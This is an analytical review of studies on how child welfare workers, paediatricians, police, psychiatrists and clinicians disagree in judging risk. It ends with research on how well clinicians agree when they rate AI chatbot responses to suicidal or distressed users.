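*A Cross-Country Comparison of Child Welfare Systems and Workers' Responses to Children* (Berrick, Dickens and colleagues, 2017) used a much larger sample of 1,027 workers in Norway, Finland, England and California. It described a brother and sister, aged 11 and 9, whose parents had learning difficulties and mental health problems. The children were far behind at school and lacked basic social skills, and a psychologist blamed a lack of stimulation and help at home. The table gives the percentage of workers who agreed with each statement.

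| Statement | Norway | Finland | England | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents are probably neglecting the children | 63 | 35 | 47 | 13 |
| My workplace would provide services | 85 | 95 | 55 | 77 |
| My workplace would consider preparing to remove the children | 54 | 7 | 23 | 2 |

Norwegian workers were nearly eight times as likely as Finnish workers to expect preparations for the child's removal, although both countries have systems built around family services and the researchers had expected similar answers. Berrick and colleagues speculate that Norwegian workers may trust foster care more, or may be thinking ahead to what would happen if help at home failed.

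Workers can agree on a response without agreeing about the harm. Finnish workers split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and taking no position on whether the parents were neglectful, yet 95% expected their workplace to help. A Finnish family can get help without anyone calling the situation neglect, so this disagreement made little difference to the expected response. In England, nearly half saw neglect but only 55% expected services. Berrick and colleagues attribute this to the high thresholds that English agencies use to ration limited resources.

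Some of the gaps between countries may come from how the questions were worded. The Finnish translation put more emphasis on the parents' blame, and the Californian survey used the term "child removal" where the others used "care order". The last two statements also concern what the workplace would do, so the answers to them combine workers' own views with their beliefs about their employers.

Variation within each country is harder to explain this way, because colleagues answered the same questions. The researchers expected more variation in Norway and Finland, where workers rely on professional discretion, than in England and California, where they follow more formal procedures. California, where most counties use statistical tools to score risk, did have the least variation. But England had the most, despite a national assessment framework and detailed procedures. English workers may agree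 less than Californian workers because their framework guides judgment without requiring a score for each item. This explanation is tentative, because the study covered only four countries and its response rates were low or unknown.

### What raises or lowers a worker's threshold

*Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making* (Gibbs, Coughlan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies of decisions about neglect. The evidence about working conditions was more consistent than the evidence about the workers themselves.

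The evidence on experience is mixed. Two surveys found that workers with more experience in child welfare had higher thresholds, and a third found no association. A social worker interviewed for another study said newly qualified colleagues sometimes want to remove a child when a more experienced worker would say the case doesn't meet the threshold. Among the students in Wales and New Zealand, those with at least three years' experience in social care rated the initial risk lower, but their views on whether the case met the threshold were similar to the other students'. In that study, experience seems to have affected risk assessments more than thresholds.

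In the four-country comparison, by contrast, English workers with longer service were more likely to see neglect, and longer-serving Norwegians were more likely to expect preparations for removal. Experience may therefore affect judgment differently in different systems. Workers might become slower to remove children after seeing others do badly in care, or quicker after seeing families fail to improve.

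There is less evidence on job role. In one survey, investigators rated neglect as more serious than staff who provided services did, but the difference was statistically significant only for emotional neglect. Some of the investigators may have come from other professions, such as the police, so the difference could reflect their training more than their role. In Keddell's study, workers from non-governmental organisations were more common in the risk-averse group. Gibbs and colleagues found contradictory results for workers' age and only one study that examined gender, which showed no effect.

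Attitudes to removal probably matter more. *Child welfare attitudes, risk assessments and intervention recommendations* (Davidson-Arad and Benbenishty, 2014) compared 210 Israeli child protection workers with 263 social work students. The workers were more opposed to removal, more in favour of returning children to their families and less favourable towards residential care. They may have learned these views on the job, or people who favour removal may be more likely to leave. Gibbs and colleagues note that research on maltreatment in general has found some association between attitudes to removal and decisions, but that training and professional culture may weaken the effect in practice.

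Workload has a clearer effect. Nine studies examined stress, and they consistently suggested that overloaded workers let more neglect pass before they intervene. One social worker said that staff "only have time to take the most in need" and described borderline referrals that the service turned away several times before anyone acted. Overloaded workers may intervene later partly because they come to see neglect as normal, which would change their assessments as well as their thresholds. But a worker can also believe that a child needs help and turn the case away because three others are worse, so that the threshold depends on how many cases arrive that week.

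Local services and procedures also affect judgments. In three studies, workers were less likely to recommend removal when the family could get other support. Observers also found that definitions of neglect varied slightly between teams and supervisors, though in only two research projects. The effect of assessment tools is unclear. Social workers who used a tool that emphasised future risk were more likely to pass neglect cases on for continuing support, but workers often left parts of such forms incomplete. Gibbs and colleagues noted in their 2024 review that training in standardised tools only partly improved consistency.

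Thresholds also seem to fall after newspapers report a child's death. Two studies that observed social workers found more defensive practice after such cases. This resembles the drift after a missed case in Sheldrick and colleagues' model, but here a case missed by one agency can also change how workers who never met the child behave.

Most of the evidence about workers' characteristics comes from vignettes, and none of the 39 studies compared decisions with what later happened to the children. So although researchers can say that workload raises thresholds, they cannot say which threshold is best for children.

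### How well workers predict what happens next

If some workers could reliably foresee harm, an agency could settle disagreements by following their judgment. Wilkins and Meindl (2023) tested the accuracy of such forecasts in *Can Social Workers Estimate the Likelihood of Future Actions and Events?* They removed the names from 12 real referrals to English children's services and asked 581 social workers to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, of various later events. One question was whether a boy living with a violent, drug-using uncle would come into care within six months. They then compared 21,193 forecasts with the case files.

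Events that the social workers thought more likely did happen more often, but the social workers overestimated the chance of almost everything. They were most accurate when they thought an event very unlikely. Weather forecasters once overestimated too. In rain forecasts from 1950 that Wilkins and Meindl use for comparison, it rained only half the time when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more.

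Wilkins and Meindl (2024) report in *Measuring the ratio of true-positive to false-positive judgements* that social workers did better than chance on all but one of the 12 referrals, but with many false alarms. Nordmo and colleagues describe the overall result of this line of research as close to chance, which seems too harsh for this study.

Overestimating risk can lower a worker's threshold without their knowledge. Suppose a worker intends to act when the chance of serious harm reaches 30%, but their estimates are twice the true chance. They will act when the true chance is 15%. A colleague who has the same intention but estimates accurately will disagree with them about every case between 15% and 30%, although both would give the same answer if asked how much risk is acceptable.

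Some of the forecasting errors may come more from misjudging agencies than from misjudging families. Several questions were about what the local authority would do, such as whether it would hold a strategy meeting or put the child on a protection plan, so a social worker had to guess other people's thresholds as well as the danger to the child. Nordmo and colleagues point out that families may conceal abuse and victims may not report it, so even records of harm are an imperfect test.

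Studies of real decisions give very different impressions of accuracy. Wilkins and Meindl cite one by Forrester, who followed 400 referrals that social workers had closed fairly quickly. Only 11 of the children were referred again because of actual or suspected maltreatment, which suggests few misses, though the count excludes unreported abuse. Farmer and Lutman followed 138 cases of children who had gone home from care, and found that 59% of the children were maltreated again within five years. Neither figure measures social workers' accuracy in general, because the first study covered mostly cases that had seemed minor and the second covered children whose families had already failed to keep them safe.

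### Short descriptions and real teams

Vignette studies are limited because workers judge each case from a short written description, whereas in practice they can visit the home, telephone the school and talk to the parents. Nordmo and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't reflect how Norwegian services typically decide, because a team reviews the whole case file before any major decision. Much of the noise in individual scores might therefore disappear before it affects a family.

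The students' answers give this objection some support, because students who disagreed about the risk mostly agreed on a next step that would have given them more facts. At the first stage, 60% rated the risk as substantial or high, but 95% would have visited the family, 79% would have collected more information from other professionals, and all of them would have taken some action.

But they converged later because the survey showed everyone those facts. Wilkins and Keddell point out that a worker who sees little risk in a real case is more likely to close it, and then nobody discovers the facts that would have changed the worker's mind. That danger seems small for this family, since nearly all the students would have visited. It is greater in an office where overworked staff turn away borderline referrals. Early decisions often depend on very little information, so a short vignette resembles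 a first screening more closely than it resembles a decision to remove a child.

Vignettes may understate some of the disagreement in real cases because they give every worker the same facts. Two workers who visit the same home may ask different questions and notice different things, so they can differ in the evidence they have as well as in how they judge it.

Teams reduce noise only to the extent that their members' errors are independent. If all the noise came from individuals, averaging four members' independent scores would halve it. But if half of the squared noise came from habits shared by the whole office, averaging would reduce the noise by only about 21%. Averaging would probably help less if members discussed a case before forming their own opinions. If a team has grown used to neglect, its members may agree on a threshold that another office would find far too high.

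Actual decisions vary between places. Nordmo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rustad and others, which found that the threshold for investigating referrals differed substantially between Norwegian counties. Berrick and colleagues note that researchers have found wide variation within England since the 1980s. The studies of real practice in the 2025 review found that better-resourced teams intervened at lower thresholds. Reviewing cases in teams has evidently not removed the differences between offices.

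Unlike vignette studies, regional comparisons use real decisions, but the families differ, so a county that investigates more referrals may simply receive more serious ones. That can't explain disagreement in vignette studies, where workers all judge the same cases. It is therefore reasonable to think that some of the regional variation comes from the people and offices making the decisions, though reliability scores from vignette questionnaires can't be used to calculate how much.

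Differences between regions do not show which one has the right threshold. Wilkins and Meindl describe a study that compared how often English local authorities took children into care and how this related to families' needs. Dickens and others, who conducted the study, concluded that it is hard to say whether some children who need to be in care are not.

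## Doctors, police and mental health staff deciding when to act

Child protection workers often learn of a child only because someone else, such as a doctor, reported a concern. A paediatrician treating a toddler's broken arm must decide whether the injury looks suspicious enough to report, and the law usually defines that threshold with a phrase rather than a number. Police officers and psychiatrists use similar phrases when they decide whether someone in a mental health crisis is dangerous.

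### What paediatricians mean by "reasonable suspicion"

In the United States, doctors must file a report when they have "reasonable suspicion" that a child has been abused. German law doesn't oblige doctors to report, but it sets a similar standard, "gewichtige Anhaltspunkte" (literally "weighty evidence"). In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (2022), Berthold, Clemens and colleagues asked 1,581 German paediatricians two questions about how strong a suspicion must be to meet this standard. They compared the answers with those of 1,249 paediatricians in Pennsylvania, whom Benjamin Levi and others had earlier asked the same questions.

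Doctors rank the possible explanations for an injury from most to least likely. For the first question, the respondents marked how high abuse would have to come on such a list of ten. For the second, they marked how probable abuse would have to be, on a line from 0 to 100%. Neither question described a particular child, so the doctors could not differ by reading a case differently, which makes the surveys an unusually direct measure of thresholds.

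| | Germany | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse must be among the top three explanations | 63.0% | 48.1% |
| A rank below fifth can be enough | 12.4% | 22.7% |
| The probability of abuse must be at least 50% | 78.2% | 68.5% |
| Most common answer for the probability | 80% (chosen by 21.0%) | 50% (chosen by 25.3%) |

The probabilities are surprisingly high. By the cost formula, a doctor who reports only at 80% is treating a needless report as four times as bad as a missed case of abuse. A fifth of German paediatricians seem unlikely to hold that view, given that the American radiologists' decisions about pneumonia implied thresholds of only 11% to 15%. Perhaps many respondents used the line to express how serious a suspicion should feel, without meaning the number literally.

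Their answers to the ranking question support this reading. The probabilities of competing explanations can't add up to more than 100%, so an explanation ranked second can be at most 50% likely, one ranked third at most 33%, and one ranked fifth at most 20%. Yet most doctors in both countries required abuse to be at least 50% likely, and most also accepted a rank between second and fifth. Berthold and colleagues found this contradiction within individuals as well as across the groups.

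Suppose a paediatrician thinks a child's injury is 45% likely to be an accident, 30% likely to be bone disease and 25% likely to be abuse. A doctor who says abuse must be at least 50% likely before she reports it, but also that it need only be the third most likely explanation, should stay silent by the first standard and report by the second. This assumes that only one explanation is true. A child with brittle bones can also have a violent parent, but such overlaps are probably too rare to explain most of the contradictory answers. Doctors' answers about one standard explained only 36% of the variation in their answers about the other in Pennsylvania, and 12% in Germany. The same doctor might therefore report a case or not depending on whether a colleague asks "how likely is abuse?" or "what else could it be?"

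German doctors wanted somewhat stronger suspicion on both scales. A legal duty to report might lower the threshold, which would explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish that because Levi's survey dates from 2005 and the German one from 2019 and 2020, and the two legal phrases don't mean quite the same thing. The response rates also differed. It was 60% in Pennsylvania, where each doctor received a paper form and five dollars, but only 9.1% in Germany. Doctors within each country differed from one another more than the two countries did, so a legal phrase evidently leaves a lot of room for personal thresholds, whether or not reporting is compulsory.

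Stated thresholds may also be a poor guide to what doctors do. In Pennsylvania, doctors who had reported the most cases gave a threshold probability about five points lower than those who had reported none. That gap is small given how much their reporting differed, although some doctors see more injured children than others.

### Police officers and emergency calls

Wire, Mitchell and Schiess (2024), in *Consistently inconsistent*, ran a noise audit in two American police agencies. Staff read descriptions of calls involving people with mental illness and chose their preferred course of action. Each person saw one of two versions of every call, assigned at random and differing in a single detail. They found extensive pattern noise among commanders and patrol officers alike, in both agencies and across varied situations.

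The disagreement among commanders is the more troubling result, because an agency can't train its patrol officers to follow the commanders' standard until the commanders agree on one.

The participants chose between actions and didn't score the danger, so some of the pattern noise may reflect different thresholds, as with Reviewers A and B. Police responses also don't form a neat scale from mild to severe, so two officers might agree about how dangerous a man is and still prefer different ways of getting him help.

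Officers arrive with someone else's assessment already in mind. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024), a US think tank, summarises research by Gillooly on the people who answer emergency calls. Officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to code a mental health or public assault call as high priority at the scene if the dispatch centre had already coded it that way. Gillooly also found that call-takers vary, and recommended more specific definitions for subjective categories such as "emotionally disturbed persons". An officer who confirms a call-taker's rating is therefore not giving a fully independent second opinion, and some of the agreement between the two ratings would exist only because the officer had heard the first one.

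### Psychiatrists and involuntary admission

When a psychiatrist admits a patient against their will, the patient loses their freedom for days or longer, but a patient who is sent home may die. In *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization for patients*, Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026) gave 246 psychiatrists and trainees at eight American academic departments a set of emergency cases and asked whether they would admit or discharge each patient. About 31% of those invited took part.

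Two of the cases were meant to be easy. Every participant admitted the patient who clearly needed admission, and all but one discharged the patient who clearly didn't. On the five difficult cases that counted towards the score, the average participant admitted 48% of the patients, but some admitted all five and others none.

Each psychiatrist judged only five cases, so a range that wide could arise by chance. If all 246 had the same 48% chance of admitting each patient, about 16 of them would still have admitted all five or none. The standard deviation of their admission rates would have been 22 percentage points, compared with the actual 25. On these numbers, lasting differences in how readily psychiatrists admit patients account for only about a fifth of the variance in admission rates, or somewhat more if some cases drew more admissions than others. Most of the rest would be disagreement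 about particular patients, much as with the Norwegian child welfare workers.

The lasting differences do seem real, because they correlated with the psychiatrists' work and beliefs. Among fully trained psychiatrists, those who worked on inpatient wards admitted far more of the hypothetical patients than those who didn't, by nearly one standard deviation. Those with experience of specialised psychiatric emergency services admitted fewer. Age, gender and years of practice made no detectable difference. Fully trained psychiatrists who believed more strongly that involuntary admission helps patients were also more willing to use it (a correlation of 0.32). This fits the cost formula, because someone who expects more good from acting should act at a lower risk. But Lavie and colleagues didn't ask for risk scores, so the ward psychiatrists may instead have thought the patients were in more danger.

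#### Emergency physicians in Pittsburgh

Decisions about real admissions vary too. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examined 16,630 evaluations by 424 physicians in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When relatives, police or medical staff bring someone to an emergency department there as a possible danger to themselves or others, a physician must evaluate the person within two hours. The next available physician takes the case, so patients are assigned to physicians almost at random. The study excluded repeat evaluations because hospitals sometimes try to give a returning patient the same physician.

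Physicians ordered a hold of up to five days in 78% of evaluations. The rate was 64% for a physician at the 5th percentile and 93% for one at the 95th, according to *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), the researchers' summary on Liberty Street Economics. Some of this gap is due to chance. The average physician made only 39 of these evaluations, so one with a true rate of 78% could easily record 70% or 85%. Even so, the researchers estimate that 43% of the patients were cases in which some physicians would have ordered a hold and others would have released the patient.

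Emanuel and colleagues also measured what happened to patients afterwards, which almost none of the vignette studies can do. They compared patients who happened to get a physician who hospitalised often with patients whose physician rarely did. In the judgment-call cases, hospitalisation raised the chance of a violent crime charge within three months by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 3.3%. It raised the chance of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. Hospitalised patients in these cases also earned less later, and more of them used a homeless shelter for the first time. They were not noticeably more likely to take their medication or attend outpatient care.

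If this is right, the physicians with the lowest thresholds were causing some of the harm they wanted to prevent. The findings are preliminary, come from one county and don't apply to patients whom every physician would hospitalise. The calculation also assumes that physicians who hospitalise more people would generally admit the patients their more reluctant colleagues admit. That holds if physicians differ only in their thresholds, but it can fail if they also differ in skill, as the radiologists did, or disagree about particular patients. The result is still a strong reason to doubt that admission is the safe choice whenever a physician is unsure.

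Emanuel and colleagues report that in 2012, two years before their data begin, a man with a history of involuntary hospitalisation opened fire at a psychiatric hospital in Pittsburgh, killing two people and injuring seven. They have no doubt that the shooting influenced physicians' later decisions in judgment calls. Hospital administrators also told them that exhausted relatives and frightened neighbours press physicians to hospitalise people. Physicians hear from relatives and neighbours at once, but are much less likely to hear from a patient who lost a job because of a needless admission.

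#### When a second doctor looks again

*Factors Affecting the Agreement Between Emergency Psychiatrists and General Practitioners* covers 189 patients whom general practitioners had referred for involuntary hospitalisation. Emergency psychiatrists rejected 66 of the referrals (35%), and the rejection rate varied widely with the reason for referral. They rejected 5 of the 51 referrals for psychotic, manic or severely melancholic symptoms, 30 of the 99 for suicidal thoughts or crises, and 24 of the 30 for agitation or aggression alone.

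The psychiatrists also rejected referrals much more often when the patient had alcohol in their system (42 of 55, compared with 24 of the other 134). Some of these patients may have sobered up or calmed down between the two examinations, so both doctors could have been right at the time. Psychosis rarely passes in a few hours, which may be partly why the doctors agreed about it much more often. Overturned decisions in real cases therefore overstate disagreement when the situation can change between the two judgments.

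### Judging the risk of suicide

Emergency staff who see suicidal patients often have to decide without a psychiatrist. In *Suicide Risk Assessment in Australian Emergency Departments*, Weiland, Cotter and colleagues (2014) gave doctors and nurses five written cases and asked them to rate the risk from 1 to 10. The staff then chose between admission, a visit from a community team within 24 hours, and an appointment with a general practitioner within a week. The researchers conclude that the decisions were uniform.

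Decisions on a case counted as uniform if the most popular option had clearly more than half the votes, after allowing for sampling error, which is a lenient test. The share choosing the most popular option ranged from 92.4%, for a mother whose child had found her drunk with a noose, to 58.6%, for a man with schizophrenia who had been stockpiling his medication to take an overdose. Two clinicians picked at random would disagree about whether to admit the man 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin. The response rate was only 7.7%, and clinicians with a special interest in suicide may have been more likely to reply.

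Clinicians agreed about some patients. For a young woman who had cut herself after an incident with a coworker, 97% chose some form of discharge, although only 72% chose the same follow-up. The level of agreement therefore depends on how many options the researchers distinguish.

Weiland and colleagues collected risk scores as well as decisions, so their results also give some evidence about why clinicians disagreed. For the man with schizophrenia, each extra point of perceived risk multiplied the odds of admission by about four, so differences in risk assessment clearly contributed. But at least half of the clinicians scored his risk between 6 and 8. Because the scores were that close and the decisions that evenly split, clinicians probably also had different thresholds for admission.

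In four of the five cases, clinicians who chose admission were more confident than those who chose discharge. Weiland and colleagues think clinicians see admission as the less risky option. The results from Pittsburgh suggest this confidence may sometimes be misplaced, although the Australian clinicians were not necessarily choosing to admit anyone by force.

Other studies of suicide risk have found more disagreement. *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals* (Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 vignette study by Kolochowski and others that found low agreement among both trained psychotherapists and psychology students. The raters agreed more about low and high risk than about moderate risk. According to *How is suicide risk assessed in healthcare settings in the UK?*, a review of British research, Paterson and others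 found that 42% of psychiatrists and 78% of nurses gave significantly different risk judgments when they assessed the same case twice. If that finding holds, some of the disagreement between clinicians may be occasion noise.

#### Reading a journal entry

*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) includes the task closest to reviewing a flagged conversation. An OpenAI model wrote 125 journal entries like those patients write in a mental health app, and clinicians checked that they could pass as human. Working only from the text, five other clinicians rated each entry for suicidal thoughts as no, low, moderate or high risk.

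The five clinicians' exact agreement was 56%, with a kappa of 0.54. They agreed perfectly on the 21 entries where they were most confident, but on the 42 where they were least confident, kappa was 0.12, barely better than chance. Low confidence was therefore a useful warning of disagreement, and a team could ask for a second reading of entries that leave the first reader unsure. However, this study averaged confidence over all five clinicians, and a single reader's doubts may be a weaker signal.

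Holley and colleagues then compared the clinicians' consensus with the combined judgment of five OpenAI models. The two matched on 66% of entries using all four risk levels, and on 92% when the researchers merged the levels into "intervene" (moderate or high) and "do not intervene" (no or low). Merging the levels removes every disagreement that doesn't cross the line between low and moderate. The researchers chose that line, and the clinicians never said they would intervene at moderate risk, so the 92% doesn't measure any disagreement about where the line should be.

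### When staff agree

The most favourable evidence of consistency comes from *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth* (Laake, Roaldset and colleagues, 2024), which tested V-RISK-Y, a 12-item form for quickly judging whether a teenager is likely to become violent. Without in-depth training, 163 staff at psychiatric units and child protection institutions in Norway and Sweden used it on three written cases. The intraclass correlation was 0.81 for the total score and 0.97 for the final rating of low, moderate or high risk. Psychologists and doctors agreed about as well as nurses and social workers did. In an earlier pilot, the correlation for the total score was only 0.51. The form used in that pilot also asked how relevant each item was, which staff found confusing.

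These are far better figures than any from child protection, but the study used only three cases. The 95% confidence interval for the total score runs from 0.47 to 0.96, and the statistical model behind the 0.97 did not converge properly. The cases were also very different from each other, as the staff's final ratings show. (The table leaves out the 16 to 20 people per case who gave no usable rating.)

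| Case | Low | Moderate | High | Chance that two staff disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhad | 1 | 31 | 115 | 35% |
| Peter | 1 | 16 | 126 | 21% |
| Jeanette | 124 | 12 | 0 | 16% |

Two staff members would give Farhad different risk levels about a third of the time, despite the near-perfect correlation. It is that high because almost everyone could tell the two boys from Jeanette, and most people didn't agree on a moderate rating for any case. A simpler calculation than Laake and colleagues', using the averages and standard deviations of the total scores, gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.72 for all three cases and 0.42 for the two boys alone. The checklist may well separate dangerous teenagers from harmless ones, but its value for those in between, where the other studies found most of the disagreement, is still unknown.

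The separate items show more clearly what people can agree on. When asked about past or current violence, 152 of 163 staff answered yes for Farhad and 153 answered yes for Peter, while 137 of 153 answered no for Jeanette. When asked about severe symptoms of mental disorder, they split between yes, maybe, no and "don't know" in much the same way for all three, and the correlation was 0.01. The correlation for suspiciousness was also very low, at 0.14. Staff can look up whether a boy has hit someone, but they have to judge whether his withdrawal is a severe symptom.

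This explanation is incomplete. Staff agreed well about lack of empathy (0.88), which is hardly a plain fact, perhaps because the written cases made it obvious. In the pilot, the correlation for suspiciousness was 0.76. Agreement on an item seems to depend on how clearly the case shows it, as well as on how concrete the wording is.

*Identifying subtypes of suicidality* covers a wider range of patients. Raters sorted 75 Dutch emergency psychiatric cases into four types of suicidality, including one driven by depressive thinking and another by upheaval in the person's life. Correlations between raters ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. With 75 cases, a few extreme examples are less likely to explain this result. It suggests that clinicians can agree on quite subtle distinctions when they have clear definitions. But the raters were only classifying the type of suicidal crisis, and clinicians who agree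 on the type may still disagree about whether to admit the patient.

Asking people for a score separately from a decision doesn't guarantee agreement, because they can disagree about harm as well as about what to do. The Dutch raters and the V-RISK-Y staff were asked only for assessments. But Holley and colleagues' clinicians also gave only assessments and agreed moderately at best, as did the Norwegian child welfare workers who scored the quality of care.

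None of these studies randomly assigned some staff to use a structured form and others to rely on their own judgment of the same cases, which would be the fairest test of whether the form itself helps. Torino and colleagues published a plan for such a trial in March 2026. Half of the participants will get brief training and rate suicide risk with a standard questionnaire, the Columbia scale, and the other half will use their own judgment. The questionnaire group will choose between three levels of risk and the judgment group between nine, so the researchers plan to compare the ratings as categories.

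## Expert disagreement in labelling AI outputs as safe or harmful

AI companies ask clinicians whether a chatbot's response to a distressed user is safe, and use the answers to train and test their models. In some studies, experts have agreed little more than they would by chance, even though rating the same text might seem easier than judging a patient. In other studies, they have agreed well.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

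Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found some of the lowest agreement. They wrote prompts as if from users with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four AI models answered 90 prompts each, and three psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Two factors were the severity and likelihood of harm. The other six were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries, and how practical and encouraging the advice was. Before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings.

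The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Values below 0.40 are poor under a common guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the psychiatrists' scores typically were from the average of the three. The result was 0.598 for responses about suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The abstract says that suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category, but hallucinations produced slightly more, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is also small, at less than a third of the 0.44 that results when two raters give a response 4 and the third gives it 5. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the test compared one of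 the highest of ten categories with the lowest, which makes a significant result more likely. Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm, which is better evidence that suicide is divisive.

The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the AI's limits and advises professional help when the user needs it. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a score of 2, while Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Rater C explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing someone qualified.

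The interviews revealed three clinical outlooks. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B worried more about a response "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Rater C stressed culture, because a response that suits one community may be wrong for another and the AI can't tell who is reading. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that neither averaging the ratings nor adding raters can resolve it.

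### Which psychiatrist saw the most harm

The paper describes its harm scales inconsistently. In the appendix, 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm. The results section instead treats higher scores as meaning more harm. Because C gave the highest harm scores, it concludes that C considered the responses more dangerous and less helpful than the others did.

| Average score | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
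|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| All eight factors | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

The appendix is almost certainly right that 5 meant the least harm. The psychiatrists saw its descriptions next to every response, and if 5 had meant the most harm, their scores would imply that they thought the typical response from four leading models threatened someone's life. So C saw the least harm and B the most. C was much stricter than the others about empathy and boundaries but more lenient about harm, so the paper's description of C as the strictest rater is incomplete. C's views may still be coherent, since someone can think a response will hurt nobody and still fault it for not mentioning that it comes from an AI.

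The harm scores also cluster near the safe end. C's average of 4.78 for likelihood means that C gave at least 78% of responses the top score. Such a narrow range lowers the ICC even if the raters' scores are close. For both harm factors and all four models, the psychiatrists' average distance from their shared mean was at most 0.55, not much more than if one rater had scored a point away from the other two. The ICCs of 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood therefore make the disagreement about harm look worse than it was. They also don't show how often one psychiatrist saw serious harm where another saw none, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to act.

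Clustering of scores can't explain the result for boundaries, where scores ranged widely. It also doesn't seem to explain the result for active listening, where all three averages were between 3.5 and 4 but the ICC was only 0.295.

### Could more psychiatrists settle it?

Much of the disagreement about boundaries arose because rater C scored nearly everything lower than the others did. A rough calculation from the raters' averages suggests that this level noise makes up well over half of the squared noise on this factor. The ICC for boundaries is positive, which is only possible if the raters tended, on average, to agree slightly about which responses were better. Jafari and colleagues instead emphasise that Krippendorff's alpha for the same scores is negative (−0.203), and say that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. But alpha can fall below zero just because one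 rater's scores are much lower than the others'.

Averaging would produce statistically reliable scores, given enough raters. If other psychiatrists vary as these three do, the average of about 32 of them would reach an ICC of 0.75 for boundaries, and eight would be enough for active listening. Three people are a small basis for that assumption, but the estimate contradicts the claim that a larger pool can't help.

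Jafari and colleagues argue more convincingly that a stable average may not mean anything. When psychiatrist A gives a response 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3, but neither psychiatrist thought the response fit the rubric's description of a 3 (a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice).

The rubric probably caused some of this disagreement. Its description of a score of 2 combines the lack of a disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, and its description of a score of 4 combines a clear statement of the AI's role with a recommendation of professional care. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Asking about the disclaimer in a separate question would probably have removed much of the disagreement, although someone would still have had to decide how serious a missing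 disclaimer is. Settling that through clearer wording would mean choosing one side's view, as Oesterling and colleagues warned.

The evidence that the rest of the disagreement is principled is weaker. The psychiatrists gave their interviews after finishing the ratings, so some of their reasons may be after-the-fact justifications, as with the Basque child protection professionals. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't show whether safety-first psychiatrists in general would score as A did. No one rated a response twice, so it also can't separate lasting views from occasion noise.

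Some of the disagreement may also have come from missing facts, because the prompts were short and gave raters little information about the user. B said that each rater had to imagine who was receiving the response, and might imagine a different person. Two psychiatrists with the same principles could then disagree because one pictured an isolated teenager and the other an adult who already had a therapist. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask others to replicate it with more experts.

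### Clinicians who mostly agreed

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found much higher agreement when testing VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots. AI models played users at different levels of suicide risk and held 90 conversations of up to 20 turns each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Six clinicians took part, and three of them judged each conversation.

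The clinicians assessed whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. Each of these five dimensions could be rated as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The clinicians filled in a form of 30 specific items, and the most serious failing they identified in each dimension determined its rating.

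Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating 75% of the time. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the two extremes, best practice and high potential for harm. These splits made up 27.5% of disagreements, or about 5% of all comparisons between two clinicians. They seem to result from the form, where a different answer to a single item can move a rating from the best category to the worst. If a company acted only on ratings of "high potential for harm", these splits would matter a lot despite being rare, because the decision to act would depend on which clinician gave the rating.

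### Why the two studies differ

With all factors pooled, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.147 for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists and 0.77 for the VERA-MH clinicians. The choice of statistic doesn't explain this gap. The 0.77 figure counts all disagreements equally, but Bentley and colleagues found similar values (0.76 to 0.81) when they gave partial credit for near misses and when they corrected for ratings that the form filled in automatically.

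The VERA-MH clinicians and the psychiatrists rated different material. The VERA-MH ratings were well spread, with 31% best practice, 34% suboptimal and 24% high potential for harm, so the clinicians had real differences in quality to agree on. They also read whole conversations, while the psychiatrists saw one prompt and one response. Many VERA-MH items cover things a rater can check, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, whereas the psychiatrists had to judge how much warmth a response showed.

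The raters also differed in that all six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture may have raised agreement. The clinicians also trained beforehand and received general feedback after every 30 conversations. Every author worked for the company and held equity in its parent, so they had an interest in a good result, though they have published the ratings and the code.

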